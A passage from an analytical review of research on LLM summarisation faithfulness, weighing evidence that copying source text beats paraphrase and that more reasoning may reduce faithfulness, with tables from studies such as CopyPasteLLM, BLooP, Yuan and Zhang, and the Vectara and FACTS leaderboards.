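A clean test of claim (a), that copying beats paraphrase, would vary only how much a model copies and have people check the results. None of the main experiments fully follows this design. Some compare different models that happen to copy different amounts, which yields only correlations. Others make a model copy more by changing its training data, its prompt or the way it picks words. One experiment from August 2026 deletes individual doubtful claims, replaces them with text from the source or rewrites them.

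### Comparing models that already differ

In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) had people judge the faithfulness of sentences from summarisation models trained on two collections of news articles. The human-written summaries in the CNN and Daily Mail collection stay fairly close to the articles' wording, and models trained on it scored between 64 and 95 out of 100. Summaries in the BBC collection are mostly in new words, and models trained on it scored between 39 and 61. Durmus and colleagues concluded that summarisation models face a trade-off between new wording and faithfulness.

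Within the CNN and Daily Mail group, though, the most faithful model copied less than an older, less faithful one. BERTSUM, which builds on a pretrained language model, scored 95.03, and 39% of its three-word sequences did not appear in the article. PGC, an older design with a built-in copying mechanism, scored 70.05, and only 13% of its sequences were new. The test excluded sentences that a model had copied unbroken from the article, so these figures cover only partial copying and paraphrase. A better model can copy less and still make fewer mistakes, so comparisons between models are hard to interpret.

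Long and colleagues start by comparing six models' answers to 839 questions from RAGTruth, a public collection of model answers in which people have marked the unsupported words. The models with higher coverage and density tended to have fewer unsupported words, but the paper shows this only as a plot, without a correlation coefficient. With only six models, one or two strong ones that also quote a lot could produce most of the pattern.

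In *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*, Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues (2024) removed up to half of the weights from several models, a technique called pruning that reduces the computing power needed to run them. The heavily pruned models tended to reuse more of the source's wording, and automatic scores rated their summaries as less likely to contain hallucinations. People then compared summaries of 100 articles by the original and pruned versions of Llama-2 7B. They found more unsupported content in the original's summary in 31 cases and in the pruned model's in 14, but the pruned model left out more crucial information in 18 cases, against 5 for the original. Pruning changes too much about a model to show that copying caused either result. Still, counting only hallucinations would make the pruned model look better while missing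 its omissions.

### Training on summaries that copy more

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, varied the training data. Their main dataset was Gigaword, in which a model reads the first sentence of a news article and writes a headline. They split the training examples into four groups by the coverage of the human-written headline, then trained BART, a small summarisation model, separately on each group and, as a baseline, on all the examples. Each of the five models wrote headlines for the same 200 articles, and three annotators judged whether the article supported each headline. A model's faithfulness is the average percentage of annotators who said yes.

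| Training examples | Coverage of the model's headlines (%) | Faithfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Least extractive quarter | 50.25 | 71.83 |
| Second quarter | 60.57 | 79.50 |
| Third quarter | 73.64 | 86.67 |
| Most extractive quarter | 86.94 | 89.17 |
| All examples (baseline) | 76.12 | 83.33 |

Faithfulness rises by 17 points from the first row to the fourth, but only 2.5 of those points come with the last 13-point increase in coverage. The headlines in all four training groups averaged about eight words, so length probably doesn't explain the rise. Results on a second dataset, of how-to articles, went in the same direction.

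This is an intervention, but it may have changed more than copying. The human headlines describe whole articles, while BART was given only the first sentence. A headline with many new words may therefore contain facts from further down the article, and a model trained on such headlines could learn to add facts missing from its input. In that case, some of the loss of faithfulness attributed to new wording would come from bad training examples.

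Ladhak and colleagues' main concern was that other researchers were making their systems more faithful just by making them copy more. They therefore proposed to measure *effective faithfulness*, which compares a system with a model that copies equally much and has no special method for avoiding errors. The four models trained on quarters of the data serve as this control. Plotting their faithfulness against their coverage gives a curve. If F is a system's faithfulness, κ its coverage and C(κ) the height of the curve at that coverage, then:

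effective faithfulness = F − C(κ)

One of the methods they examined, Loss Truncation, drops training examples that the model finds very hard to predict, since these often contain unsupported material. It scored 87.17, almost four points above the baseline, but its coverage was also higher, at 79.55. That lies between the third and fourth rows of the table. Joining those two points with a straight line gives:

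C(79.55) = 86.67 + (79.55 − 73.64) / (86.94 − 73.64) × (89.17 − 86.67) ≈ 87.8

Its effective faithfulness is therefore 87.17 − 87.8, or about −0.6. A model trained on suitably extractive examples would have done at least as well without the special method. The same calculation for the other systems gives:

| System | Coverage (%) | Faithfulness (%) | Control at that coverage | Effective faithfulness |
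|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.12 | 83.33 | 87.1 | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.55 | 87.17 | 87.8 | −0.6 |
| Training only on words that the DAE score accepts | 78.23 | 86.33 | 87.5 | −1.2 |
| Learned selector | 64.58 | 84.17 | 81.7 | +2.5 |
| Human-guided selector (oracle) | 63.55 | 98.00 | 81.1 | +16.9 |

With 200 articles, gaps of two or three points could easily be chance. For each article, the oracle in the last row uses the annotators' votes to pick the most faithful headline from the four control models. If several are equally faithful, it picks the one with the most new wording. It scored 98.00, even though more than a third of its words were new. That score is somewhat inflated, because the same votes were used to choose the headlines and to score them. Still, for nearly every article, at least one of four small models wrote a headline that the annotators accepted, often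 in new words. The trade-off is therefore an average tendency of these models and not inevitable.

The learned selector was meant to do the same job without human votes. Ladhak and colleagues trained a version of the FactCC score on their annotations and used it to choose the most newly worded headline that scored as faithful. The selector was slightly more faithful than the baseline, with coverage 11.5 points lower, but fell far short of the oracle. BART could often paraphrase faithfully, but it was hard to tell when it had. Copying avoids some of that difficulty because there is less new wording to check.

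### Making a model copy as it writes

Another way to change how much a model copies is to interfere as it chooses each word. Iyer and Caragea (2026), in *BLooP*, give the model a bonus for reproducing pairs of adjacent tokens from the source. At each step, a language model assigns a score Lᵥ to every token v that could come next. If s is the token it has just written and B is the set of adjacent pairs within the source's sentences, the new score is:

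L′ᵥ = Lᵥ + α if the pair (s, v) is in B

L′ᵥ = Lᵥ otherwise

The constant α sets the strength of the bonus. Suppose a model summarising the ferry notice has just written "harbour". The notice contains "harbour authority", so "authority" gets the bonus. The model, prompt and documents stay the same, which makes this one of the cleaner tests of copying.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the bonus changed the preferred token at 7% to 10% of steps, depending on the dataset. People compared 50 pairs of summaries written with and without the bonus. They judged the version with it more faithful in 9 pairs and less faithful in 4, and saw no difference in the other 37. Iyer and Caragea call this a significant improvement, but if the bonus had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 4 would still occur about 27% of the time. The result is therefore only weak evidence that copying more makes summaries more faithful.

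Long and colleagues changed the prompt instead, and required much more copying. They compared two ordinary prompts with three of their own:

- CP-Order has the model select relevant sentences word for word and put them in a sensible order.
- CP-Link does the same, but lets the model write transitions of up to 15 words between the sentences.
- CP-Refine has the model write an answer, review it and revise it, for up to five rounds. It can stop early only if copied fragments make up at least 98% of the answer, with most of them several words long.

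The table gives results on the RAGTruth questions for DeepSeek-V3, the largest of the four models tested. Perplexity measures how hard the text is for a small language model to predict, so a high number suggests awkward writing. The last column rates how well the answers avoid false connections between separate parts of the source. An LLM judge compared the answers in pairs, and the results were turned into ratings like those used in chess, where higher is better.

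| Prompt | MiniCheck | AlignScore | Perplexity | Judge's rating on false connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer strictly from the passage | 56.42 | 59.60 | 27.52 | 1449 |
| Answer with citations | 62.32 | 64.45 | 34.63 | 1566 |
| CP-Link | 70.59 | 72.54 | 34.19 | 1360 |
| CP-Order | 75.53 | 92.87 | 59.11 | 1555 |
| CP-Refine | 77.14 | 90.02 | 22.57 | 1570 |

All three copying prompts scored higher than both ordinary ones on MiniCheck and AlignScore, though such scores can rise simply because an output shares wording with its source. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) reports a similar result for summaries of retrieved documents. Extractive summaries had the highest average MiniCheck score, while abstractive ones were closest to the reference answers. Extracting first and then writing was a compromise, almost as faithful as pure extraction.

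Copying did less well in the judge's ratings. CP-Link came last on false connections, well below both ordinary prompts, although its copied sentences were intact. The transitions probably caused this. If a system puts "As a result" between the notice's sentence about 400 weekday passengers and its sentence about the replacement bus, it has invented a reason for the bus. With Llama-3.1-8B, CP-Link also did worse than the ordinary prompts across all three datasets and both kinds of error that the judge looked for, though not with Mistral-7B. Adding just a few words to show how copied sentences relate can apparently undo much of the benefit of copying.

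Joining copied passages without linking text makes the output less fluent. With CP-Order, perplexity was about twice that of the plain prompt on DeepSeek-V3, and on Mistral-7B it rose from 19.5 to 65.6. CP-Refine showed no such loss of fluency on either model, perhaps because it can adjust the wording around a copied phrase. But it needs several rounds of writing and reviewing, so it is slower and more expensive to run.

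### Training a model to prefer copied answers

Long and colleagues then used answers from these prompts to train a model called CopyPasteLLM. They generated six answers to each of 365 questions with passages, three from the copying prompts and three from ordinary ones, and used automatic scores and an LLM judge to find the best. They then used preference training to make the model favour the best answer over the others. Where they knew the correct answer, they added it to the end of the preferred response and added wrong answers to the rejected copied responses.

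CopyPasteLLM's most striking result is on FaithEval, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The model, built on Llama-3-8B, answered 92.8% correctly. The best competing method, Context-DPO, scored 80.2% despite training on 18,000 examples.

On this test, though, an answer counts as correct if it matches the passage, and the passages support false answers. If a passage stated that magnets attract wood, "wood" would be the correct choice. GPT-4o scored only 47.5%, well below several much weaker models, presumably because it more often relied on its prior knowledge instead of the passage. FaithEval therefore rewards faithfulness at the expense of factuality. The training also helped with unaltered passages, raising average accuracy across three models and four test sets from 90.26% to 95.73%.

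The FaithEval score is also weak evidence about copying itself, because the model's whole output on this test is a single letter, A to D. The score shows that training on copied answers made the model rely more on the passage, but it can't show whether copied text contains fewer errors than paraphrased text.

The comparison with Context-DPO is also uneven. CopyPasteLLM trained on 365 questions, 241 of them from FaithEval, and Long and colleagues tested on FaithEval's remaining 759. Context-DPO had trained on ConFiQA, and it did better than CopyPasteLLM on ConFiQA questions when both started from Llama-3-8B. So each method did better on the kind of question it had trained on, although CopyPasteLLM needed far fewer training examples.

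Long and colleagues also tested their training method with parts left out. Without the copied answers in the training data, the model did consistently worse on ConFiQA, so copying does help. Without the added correct and wrong answers, accuracy often fell close to that of the untrained model. Much of the gain therefore depended on showing the model which conclusion to reach, which can be done without copying.

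Copying more did not always help. CoCoLex, another method in the comparison, steers a model towards words from the passage as it writes. When Llama-3-8B answered step by step, CoCoLex had a median coverage of 0.989, compared with 0.844 for CopyPasteLLM and 0.552 for a plain prompt. But the CoCoLex answers contained the expected answer for only 17.9% of the FaithEval questions, compared with 37.2% for CopyPasteLLM and 34.2% for the plain prompt. Long and colleagues attribute this to "blind copying", in which the model reproduces the passage without picking out the information needed to answer the question.

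The gains also depended on how clearly the passage answered the question, possibly because a passage that doesn't settle the question has nothing useful to copy. PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, records whether its expert annotators agreed on an answer easily or had to negotiate. Where they agreed easily, CopyPasteLLM raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 75.49% to 86.85%. Where they had to negotiate, accuracy rose from 48.91% to 51.27%, and with Llama-3.1-8B it fell slightly.

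### Deleting, copying or rewriting a doubtful claim

A more direct comparison comes from Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They began with 2,700 RAGTruth answers and kept the 916 that a trained detector flagged as containing unsupported content. A program split these into 7,926 claims, and a verifier, the language model Qwen-2.5-32B, estimated the probability that the source supports each one. The 3,014 claims that scored below 0.5 went to repair. Mulakkayala and colleagues produced four versions of every answer:

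- Untouched: the answer stays as it was.
- Deletion: every doubtful claim goes.
- Source substitution: the system replaces the claim with the source fragment that shares the most words with it. If the replacement fails a final check, the system deletes the claim.
- Rewriting: a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, rewrites the claim. If the rewrite fails the check, the system tries source substitution, and then deletion.

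The check rejects any number, date or name that is missing from the source, and runs the verifier again on the new text.

One answer contained the claim "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supports the possible 15-year sentence but not the arrest date. Deletion removed both details. Source substitution gave "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison", and rewriting gave "She could face 15 years in prison". Both are better than losing the supported detail, and they are about equally good.

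In another case, an answer about a restaurant described its ambiance as "classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements". Source substitution replaced this with a sentence from the source on a different subject, saying that the menu was "too scattered and overwhelming". The substitution passed the check because the source supports it, but the check doesn't test whether the new text serves the same purpose as the old. Rewriting instead shortened the original claim to "The ambiance is classy and casual".

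Three LLM judges from different model families then assessed all four versions of each answer. The table gives the percentage of answers in which each judge found at least one hallucination. The last row shows how much of the original text remained.

| | Untouched | Deletion | Source substitution | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 65.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4 | 65.3 | 69.1 | 70.5 |
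| Gemma-2-27B | 99.2 | 95.0 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| Text kept | 100 | 64.3 | 74.8 | 80.1 |

The versions ranked in the same order under all three judges, and the gap between copying and rewriting was small, at 1.3 to 3.3 percentage points, or 12 to 30 of the 916 answers. Under the Llama judge, the gap was 1.4 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The overall gap was largest under the Qwen judge, but even there the two methods differed by only four answers on the 204 summaries.

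Some of this gap may be due to length. Rewriting kept about five percentage points more of the text, and the judges assessed each answer as a whole, so the rewritten versions had more text in which a fault could occur. Length may also help explain why deletion, which kept the least text, scored best. As Mulakkayala and colleagues point out, a repair system can score arbitrarily well on this kind of measure if it deletes enough.

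The fallback rules also make the versions more alike than their names suggest. In the source-substitution version, the system substituted source text for 766 claims and deleted the other 2,248. In the rewriting version, it accepted 913 rewrites, fell back on source text for 459 claims and deleted 1,642. Both versions used the same stored verdicts on the same source fragments, so 307 of the 913 rewrites replaced source substitutions and the other 606 replaced deletions. Only about a tenth of the doubtful claims therefore received copied text in one version and a rewrite in the other. The small gap between the two columns mostly reflects the difference between rewriting a claim and deleting it.

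The verifier also flagged many supported claims for repair. Mulakkayala and colleagues could match 2,584 of the flagged claims to RAGTruth's human labels, and annotators had marked only 1,035 of these as unsupported, a precision of 0.401. The system therefore changed text in 83.5% of the answers that annotators considered clean. Neither copying nor rewriting can make an already supported claim more faithful, so these cases make it harder to compare the two.

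The judges were no better at recognising clean answers. Before any repair, they flagged hallucinations in between 74% and 98% of the answers that annotators had passed. The Qwen judge, which reported by far the largest improvements, is the same model as the verifier, so its scores may partly reflect agreement with its own earlier decisions. The ordering the judges agree on is more trustworthy than any of the percentages, but even that could reflect a shared bias toward shorter answers. The experiment did not ask people which version they would rather read.

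Qwen-2.5-7B is a small, old model, and a stronger rewriter might do better. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, used GPT-5.4 as the rewriter. It first answered 160 cardiology questions from memory. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked each claim against European treatment guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the rejected claims, for up to three rounds. They repeated this three times with four search set-ups, and people then audited all 606 first-round rejections.

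The checker was again the weak point. Only 284 of its 606 rejections (47%) concerned real errors. Many of these were the same claim repeated across runs, and Masimov and colleagues grouped them into 59 distinct errors. GPT-5.4 fully corrected 38 of them, but its rewriting also damaged 19 distinct claims, including 15 correct ones that the checker had wrongly rejected. The audit found 49 real errors in the final answers, 17 of which the correction process had introduced. Only 1.7% of final answers still contained known errors, but a doctor's blind review suggested that about 3% of the claims the checker had accepted were also wrong.

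This experiment had no copying condition, so it doesn't show whether copying the source would have been safer than GPT-5.4's rewrites. Most of the wrong claims the audit confirmed were nearly right, with errors such as a shifted threshold or a recommendation stated too strongly. Copying the guideline's sentence would preserve the threshold and the strength of the recommendation, if the system found the right sentence.

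## Does more reasoning make summaries less faithful?

Claim (b) is that less reasoning beats more. Few studies test this by changing only how much one model reasons, and their results are mixed. Many others compare reasoning models with different models. Yuan and Zhang made both kinds of comparison. They also tried a looser form of "more reasoning", prompting an ordinary model to take extra steps before or after writing.

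### Eight ways to prompt for reasoning

The ordinary model was GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason internally. It summarised 100 documents from each of eight datasets: news articles, bundles of related news articles, chat conversations, Reddit posts, how-to articles, scientific papers from arXiv, book chapters, and tables of scientific results. A plain prompt asked for a concise summary that kept all the essential facts and added nothing. The eight strategies add steps to this:

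- Four give the model extra material to write from. *Chain-of-thought* has it identify the main people, dates and events first. *Extract-then-write* has it pick out the key sentences. *Question-guided* summarising has it write four to eight questions about the document and answer them. *Cited* summarising has it link each summary sentence to between one and three source sentences, which it may not copy.
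- Two organise the work. *Decomposition* splits the document into chunks, summarises each one and merges the results. *Plan-then-write* starts with an outline.
- Two review the result. *Iterative refinement* criticises a draft and revises it. *Self-consistency* writes three summaries with the plain prompt, and an LLM judge picks the best.

Three reasoning models from OpenAI (o1, o3 and GPT-5) received the plain prompt and ran at medium effort.

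Yuan and Zhang measured faithfulness with SummaC and AlignScore, which compare a summary with its source. They measured quality with ROUGE and BERTScore, which compare the summary with a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE counts shared words and phrases, and BERTScore uses a language model to estimate how similar their meanings are.

### A trade-off that depends on one dataset

Across the 12 systems, those with higher BERTScores tended to have lower AlignScores (correlation −0.685, p = 0.014). Yuan and Zhang interpret this as a trade-off between quality and faithfulness. Most prompting strategies produced summaries that resembled the human ones but had low AlignScores, while the reasoning models showed the opposite pattern. GPT-5 had the highest average on both faithfulness scores.

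The correlation depends heavily on the three reasoning models. Among the nine systems that use GPT-4.1, it is only about −0.3, which could easily be due to chance. The correlation also depends on the arXiv papers, as the table shows.

| System | BERTScore | AlignScore, all eight datasets | AlignScore, arXiv papers | AlignScore, other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 85.2 | 72.2 | 83.5 | 70.6 |
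| Extract-then-write | 86.1 | 61.7 | 12.1 | 68.9 |
| Question-guided | 85.2 | 62.1 | 29.7 | 66.7 |
| Cited | 86.1 | 62.2 | 11.9 | 69.4 |
| Decomposition | 85.1 | 67.3 | 66.1 | 67.7 |
| Plan-then-write | 84.9 | 60.3 | 10.9 | 67.3 |
| Iterative refinement | 85.7 | 60.1 | 8.5 | 67.8 |
| Self-consistency | 86.2 | 60.0 | 6.4 | 67.7 |
| o1 | 83.8 | 65.7 | 31.7 | 70.6 |
| o3 | 83.8 | 69.6 | 88.3 | 67.0 |
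| GPT-5 | 82.5 | 72.9 | 91.6 | 70.2 |

The last two columns involve some interpretation, because the published breakdown seems to list most systems' scores in alphabetical order of dataset rather than in the order of its column headings. Read alphabetically, the scores for scientific tables are close to 100, which matches the paper's text. The table omits chain-of-thought because the published faithfulness scores for it are identical to those from a separate test in which the prompt included two worked examples.

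On the other seven datasets, all 11 systems score between 66.7 and 70.6. The plain prompt and o1 score highest, and o3 is second from last. The large differences in the overall averages therefore come mostly from the arXiv papers.

Those arXiv scores are hard to believe. Self-consistency chooses among summaries written with the plain prompt, yet it scored 6.4 while the plain prompt scored 83.5. Human raters found the two about equally faithful on arXiv papers, at 4.20 and 4.15 out of 5. Adding two worked examples to the plain prompt also cut its score to 26.1. Summary length may be part of the reason. Every system whose summaries averaged about 5% of the paper's length or less scored below 32, while most systems that wrote longer ones scored above 66. Whatever the cause, AlignScore probably measured more than faithfulness on these papers.

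### How people rated the summaries

The human ratings are better evidence, though there are fewer of them. Two PhD students rated summaries that five of the systems wrote of arXiv papers, how-to articles and scientific tables. Yuan and Zhang also had a GPT model rate summaries, using the G-Eval method with the same criteria and 1-to-5 scale.

| System | Faithfulness (people) | Completeness (people) | Conciseness (people) | Faithfulness (LLM judge) |
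|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 4.22 | 3.82 | 4.03 | 4.97 |
| Self-consistency | 4.27 | 3.72 | 4.20 | 4.99 |
| Decomposition | 4.22 | 3.83 | 3.77 | 4.98 |
| Extract-then-write | 3.98 | 2.77 | 4.42 | 4.99 |
| GPT-5 | 4.42 | 4.48 | 3.17 | 4.96 |

People rated GPT-5's summaries the most faithful and extract-then-write's the least. The LLM judge gave all five methods nearly perfect faithfulness scores, with GPT-5 last and extract-then-write tied for first. Those scores are averages over all eight datasets, but the judge's scores were just as high on the three datasets that people rated. Self-consistency uses an LLM judge to choose the best of three drafts. People rated it only 0.05 higher than the plain prompt, possibly because the judge can hardly distinguish between summaries.

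GPT-5 beat the plain prompt by only 0.20 points overall and lost to it on how-to articles, where it scored 4.45 to the plain prompt's 4.60. With two raters and no margins of error, the order could change if the test were repeated. GPT-5's lead in completeness is much larger, partly because its summaries were longer. Its summaries of arXiv papers were 10.6% of the length of the original, compared with 6.5% for the plain prompt.

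Extract-then-write had by far the lowest completeness score, at 2.77. It copies sentences from the document and then rewrites them into a summary, so the low score shows a risk of narrowing a document down before writing about it. It doesn't show how faithful the copied sentences would have been on their own.

The amount of copying does not explain why some of these systems score better on faithfulness than others. Yuan and Zhang describe the reasoning models as relatively extractive, but only GPT-5 fits that description. On their measure of new wording, GPT-5 scored 59.5%, the lowest of any system, compared with 61.3% for the plain prompt, 63.0% for o1 and 65.5% for o3. Iterative refinement used almost as little new wording as GPT-5, at 60.0%, but had one of the lowest AlignScores.

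### The vegetable-cutting article

The how-to article about cutting vegetables into thin sticks, or juliennes, recommends a length of 2–3 inches only for cooking. Its last step is to stack the slices and cut them into sticks 1/16 to 1/8 of an inch thick.

The decomposition summary applied the cooking length to every stick. The prompt for the merging step contains only the chunk summaries and some supporting facts, so a condition lost at the chunk stage cannot be restored later. The summary also claims that a consistent size will "ensure even cooking and presentation", a reason the article doesn't give. This is a small case of the elaboration that Yuan and Zhang warn about.

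Extract-then-write lost the last step, so a cook who followed its summary would end up with blocks of carrot.

The summaries from the plain prompt and GPT-5 avoided both faults but contained a different mistake. The article says vegetables "don't need to be washed with soap". The plain-prompt summary says "do not use soap", and GPT-5's says "no soap". Both forbid what the article only calls unnecessary, an error that copying the sentence would have avoided. The change is harmless here, but the same change in a medical guideline could matter a lot.

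The human reference summary makes the same mistake as decomposition. It says to chop the vegetable into 2–3 inch chunks and doesn't mention raw vegetables. ROUGE and BERTScore reward similarity to this reference, so a system can score lower for keeping a condition that the human writer dropped. GPT-5 also used bullets, which the plain prompt forbids, and this formatting could lower its similarity scores further. Part of the apparent trade-off between quality and faithfulness may therefore come from measuring quality against these references.

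### Changing how much one model reasons

Yuan and Zhang also ran GPT-5 at settings from minimal to high reasoning effort, on how-to articles, arXiv papers and scientific tables. As effort rose, AlignScore fell, SummaC fell less steeply, and ROUGE and BERTScore hardly changed. This is the most direct support for claim (b) in their paper, but it relies entirely on automatic scores because people rated GPT-5's output only at medium effort. One of those scores, AlignScore, also gave strange results on arXiv papers.

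GPT-5 became less faithful as it reasoned more, even though it was the most faithful model in the study. It may have started from a higher level because of its training, then lost some of that advantage with extra reasoning. If so, its lead over the other systems would have been larger at the minimal reasoning setting than at higher ones.

A second test kept the plain prompt and varied the reasoning budget of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from no reasoning to 1,024 tokens.

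| Dataset | AlignScore at 0 | at 256 | at 1,024 | SummaC at 0 | at 256 | at 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.4916 | 0.6156 | 0.5280 | 0.3224 | 0.3275 | 0.3180 |
| arXiv papers | 0.8779 | 0.9761 | 0.7472 | 0.4831 | 0.4756 | 0.5317 |
| Scientific tables | 0.9886 | 0.9940 | 0.9871 | 0.3074 | 0.2941 | 0.2957 |

These results give no good reason to prefer any of the three reasoning budgets. AlignScore is highest at the middle budget, 256 tokens, in all three rows, which would suggest that a little reasoning helps and more hurts. But on arXiv papers, SummaC ranks the budgets in the reverse order, with 1,024 tokens best and 256 worst, so the two scores can't both be tracking faithfulness there. There was also only one run, on 100 documents per dataset.

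*A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that shows the benefits and drawbacks of reasoning more clearly. The researchers gave 28 models a simple prompt to summarise each of 1,800 conversations, ranging from short chats to long meetings. They listed the key facts in each conversation, mostly with a language model, and had human experts settle doubtful cases. Completeness is the percentage of these key facts that a summary includes. To measure faithfulness, they split the summaries into individual facts, had a language model check each one against the conversation, and calculated the percentage that were supported.

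Reasoning models wrote much more complete summaries, but the summaries were no more faithful. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 71.7% on completeness and 95.7% on faithfulness, compared with 60.1% and 96.2% for DeepSeek-V3. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B was 93.9% faithful, and the non-reasoning version was 95.3% faithful. Both versions of GLM-4.6 scored 95.5% on faithfulness.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasoning increases the risk of hallucination. The reasoning version of DeepSeek gave one more unsupported fact in every 200 but included about 12 more of every 100 key facts, and many readers would accept that exchange. The Qwen difference is more worrying because the share of unsupported facts rises by almost a third, from 4.7% to 6.1%. The two versions of each model may also differ in training, so even these comparisons don't completely isolate the effect of reasoning.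 Zhou and colleagues also found that models that reasoned for longer were not reliably more complete or more faithful, and that some models reasoned less about more complex conversations.

A University of Hong Kong test scored factuality and faithfulness separately and compared some models with and without extended reasoning. With reasoning, Claude 4 Opus rose from 64 to 73 on factuality but fell from 96 to 92 on faithfulness. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro rose from 57 to 60 on factuality and fell from 88 to 84 on faithfulness. GPT-5 scored 100 on faithfulness both in its thinking mode and in the mode that automatically sets how much it thinks. The faithfulness scores in the ranking are all multiples of four, which would fit a test of only 25 items. If so, a four-point difference could come from a single answer. The direction of the results is still plausible, because a model can use extra reasoning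 to check what it recalls, and that helps most when it has no document to rely on.

*Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026), the most recent experiment on effort, compares low and high effort on the same 1,000 scientific papers, with one prompt per paper at each setting. The average share of GPT-5.5's references that passed verification rose from 78.3% at low effort to 84.8% at high effort. Producing real references is a different task from summarising a supplied document, so the result doesn't contradict Yuan and Zhang, but it is evidence against the idea that more reasoning generally leads a model to invent more.

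### The leaderboards

Much of the public concern about reasoning and hallucination goes back to early 2025, when Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* reported hallucination rates of 14.3% for R1 and 3.9% for V3. Those figures came from HHEM, Vectara's own detector. The difference was smaller when Vectara had pairs of LLM judges assess the same summaries. Zhou and colleagues later found an even smaller difference on different documents.

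| Method | R1 | V3 | R1 ÷ V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM: share of summaries with a hallucination | 14.3% | 3.9% | 3.7 |
| Pairs of LLM judges, three pairings | 3.1–4.4% | 2.0–3.0% | about 1.5 |
| Zhou and colleagues: share of facts without support | 4.3% | 3.8% | 1.1 |

R1 did worse by every method, but how much worse depends largely on the method. HHEM's median scores for the two models were almost the same, at 0.91 and 0.93, but R1's scores varied far more, so more of its summaries fell below the cut-off of 0.5. Vectara suspected that many of these were borderline cases.

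For OpenAI's models, the methods even gave opposite rankings. HHEM measured a hallucination rate of 2.4% for the reasoning model o1 and 1.5% for GPT-4o, but every pair of judges rated o1 more faithful. Vectara concluded that it was too early to say whether reasoning makes models less faithful.

Reasoning models later did well on that leaderboard, which used fairly short documents. OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort had a hallucination rate of 0.795%, against 1.4% for GPT-5 and 1.49% for GPT-4o, according to TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did*. With so many models close together at the top, Vectara replaced the test in late 2025. The new version has over 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine and finance, about half of them technically complex. Under its prompt, summaries can be at most 20% of the article's length, and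 the model must not infer anything or use its own knowledge.

Rates rose sharply on the new test. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro, then newly released and very strong at reasoning, reached 13.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, did best with 3.3%. This ranking is weaker evidence for claim (b) than it appears, because Zhou and colleagues class Flash-Lite as a reasoning model too, and it is unclear how much it reasoned in Vectara's test. The ranking also compares models from different companies, with different sizes and training.

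Google's FACTS Grounding test asks models to respond to a request using a long document. As Google DeepMind (2024) explains, several LLM judges first decide whether the response meets the request and then whether the document fully supports it. A model therefore can't win by writing a safe sentence that doesn't help the user. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a paper of December 2025, reasoning models appear at both ends of the ranking:

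| Model | Grounding score (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 ± 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 ± 2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 ± 2.3 |
| o3 | 36.2 ± 2.2 |

OpenAI's two reasoning models in this table are 33 points apart, with its non-reasoning model GPT-4.1 in between. Whether a model reasons is therefore of little use in predicting its score. The rankings also vary from test to test. In the University of Hong Kong's test, o3 scored a perfect 100 for faithfulness and GPT-4.1 scored 80.

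As of March 2026, GPT-5.2 led FACTS Grounding with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that follows AI benchmarks. That is only two points above Gemini 2.5 Pro's earlier score. Companies have since released several generations of models, which could score quite differently.

### Why might reasoning models do worse?

Detector error probably explains part of the effect. Changing the method cut the ratio between R1 and V3 from 3.7 to about 1.5, and it reversed the result for o1 and GPT-4o. Reasoning models may write in a style that detectors handle badly, or put more information into each sentence. But detector error is unlikely to explain all of the effect, because R1 did worse than V3 on three quite different measures.

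Longer summaries are another likely cause, at least on leaderboards that judge each summary as a whole. The 50,400 summaries in the study by Zhou and colleagues contain about 1.1 million facts, or roughly 22 each. If 4% of facts lack support and the errors are independent, about 59% of summaries that long will contain at least one unsupported fact, compared with 74% of summaries that are 50% longer. This may also help explain why Vectara found more hallucinations in summaries of longer articles, while Zhou and colleagues, who counted individual facts, found the lowest faithfulness in short, casual chats. But length can't directly explain the difference between the two Qwen versions, because that comparison is per fact.

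Training could explain why reasoning models differ so much from one another. Developers train these models largely on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and reward them for working out things that the question doesn't state. Some of that habit may carry over to summaries. Vectara suggested that DeepSeek might have avoided R1's decline with more careful training, and GPT-5's large lead over o3 on FACTS shows that a reasoning model need not score badly. But training alone can't explain a change within one model as its reasoning budget rises, because its weights stay the same.

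The remaining explanation, which Yuan and Zhang prefer, is over-elaboration, where too much internal reasoning leads a model to fill gaps creatively. This is a reasonable guess about GPT-5's falling scores, but they could not see the model's reasoning, and a lower AlignScore could mean either that the model added something or that it garbled something in the source. Their clearest example of an added explanation, the one about even cooking, came from GPT-4.1 with a chunking prompt. To test the idea properly, annotators would have to mark the unsupported claims in one model's summaries at several effort levels, with length held constant, and record whether each claim adds to the source or distorts it.

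## How can text made only of copied sentences mislead?

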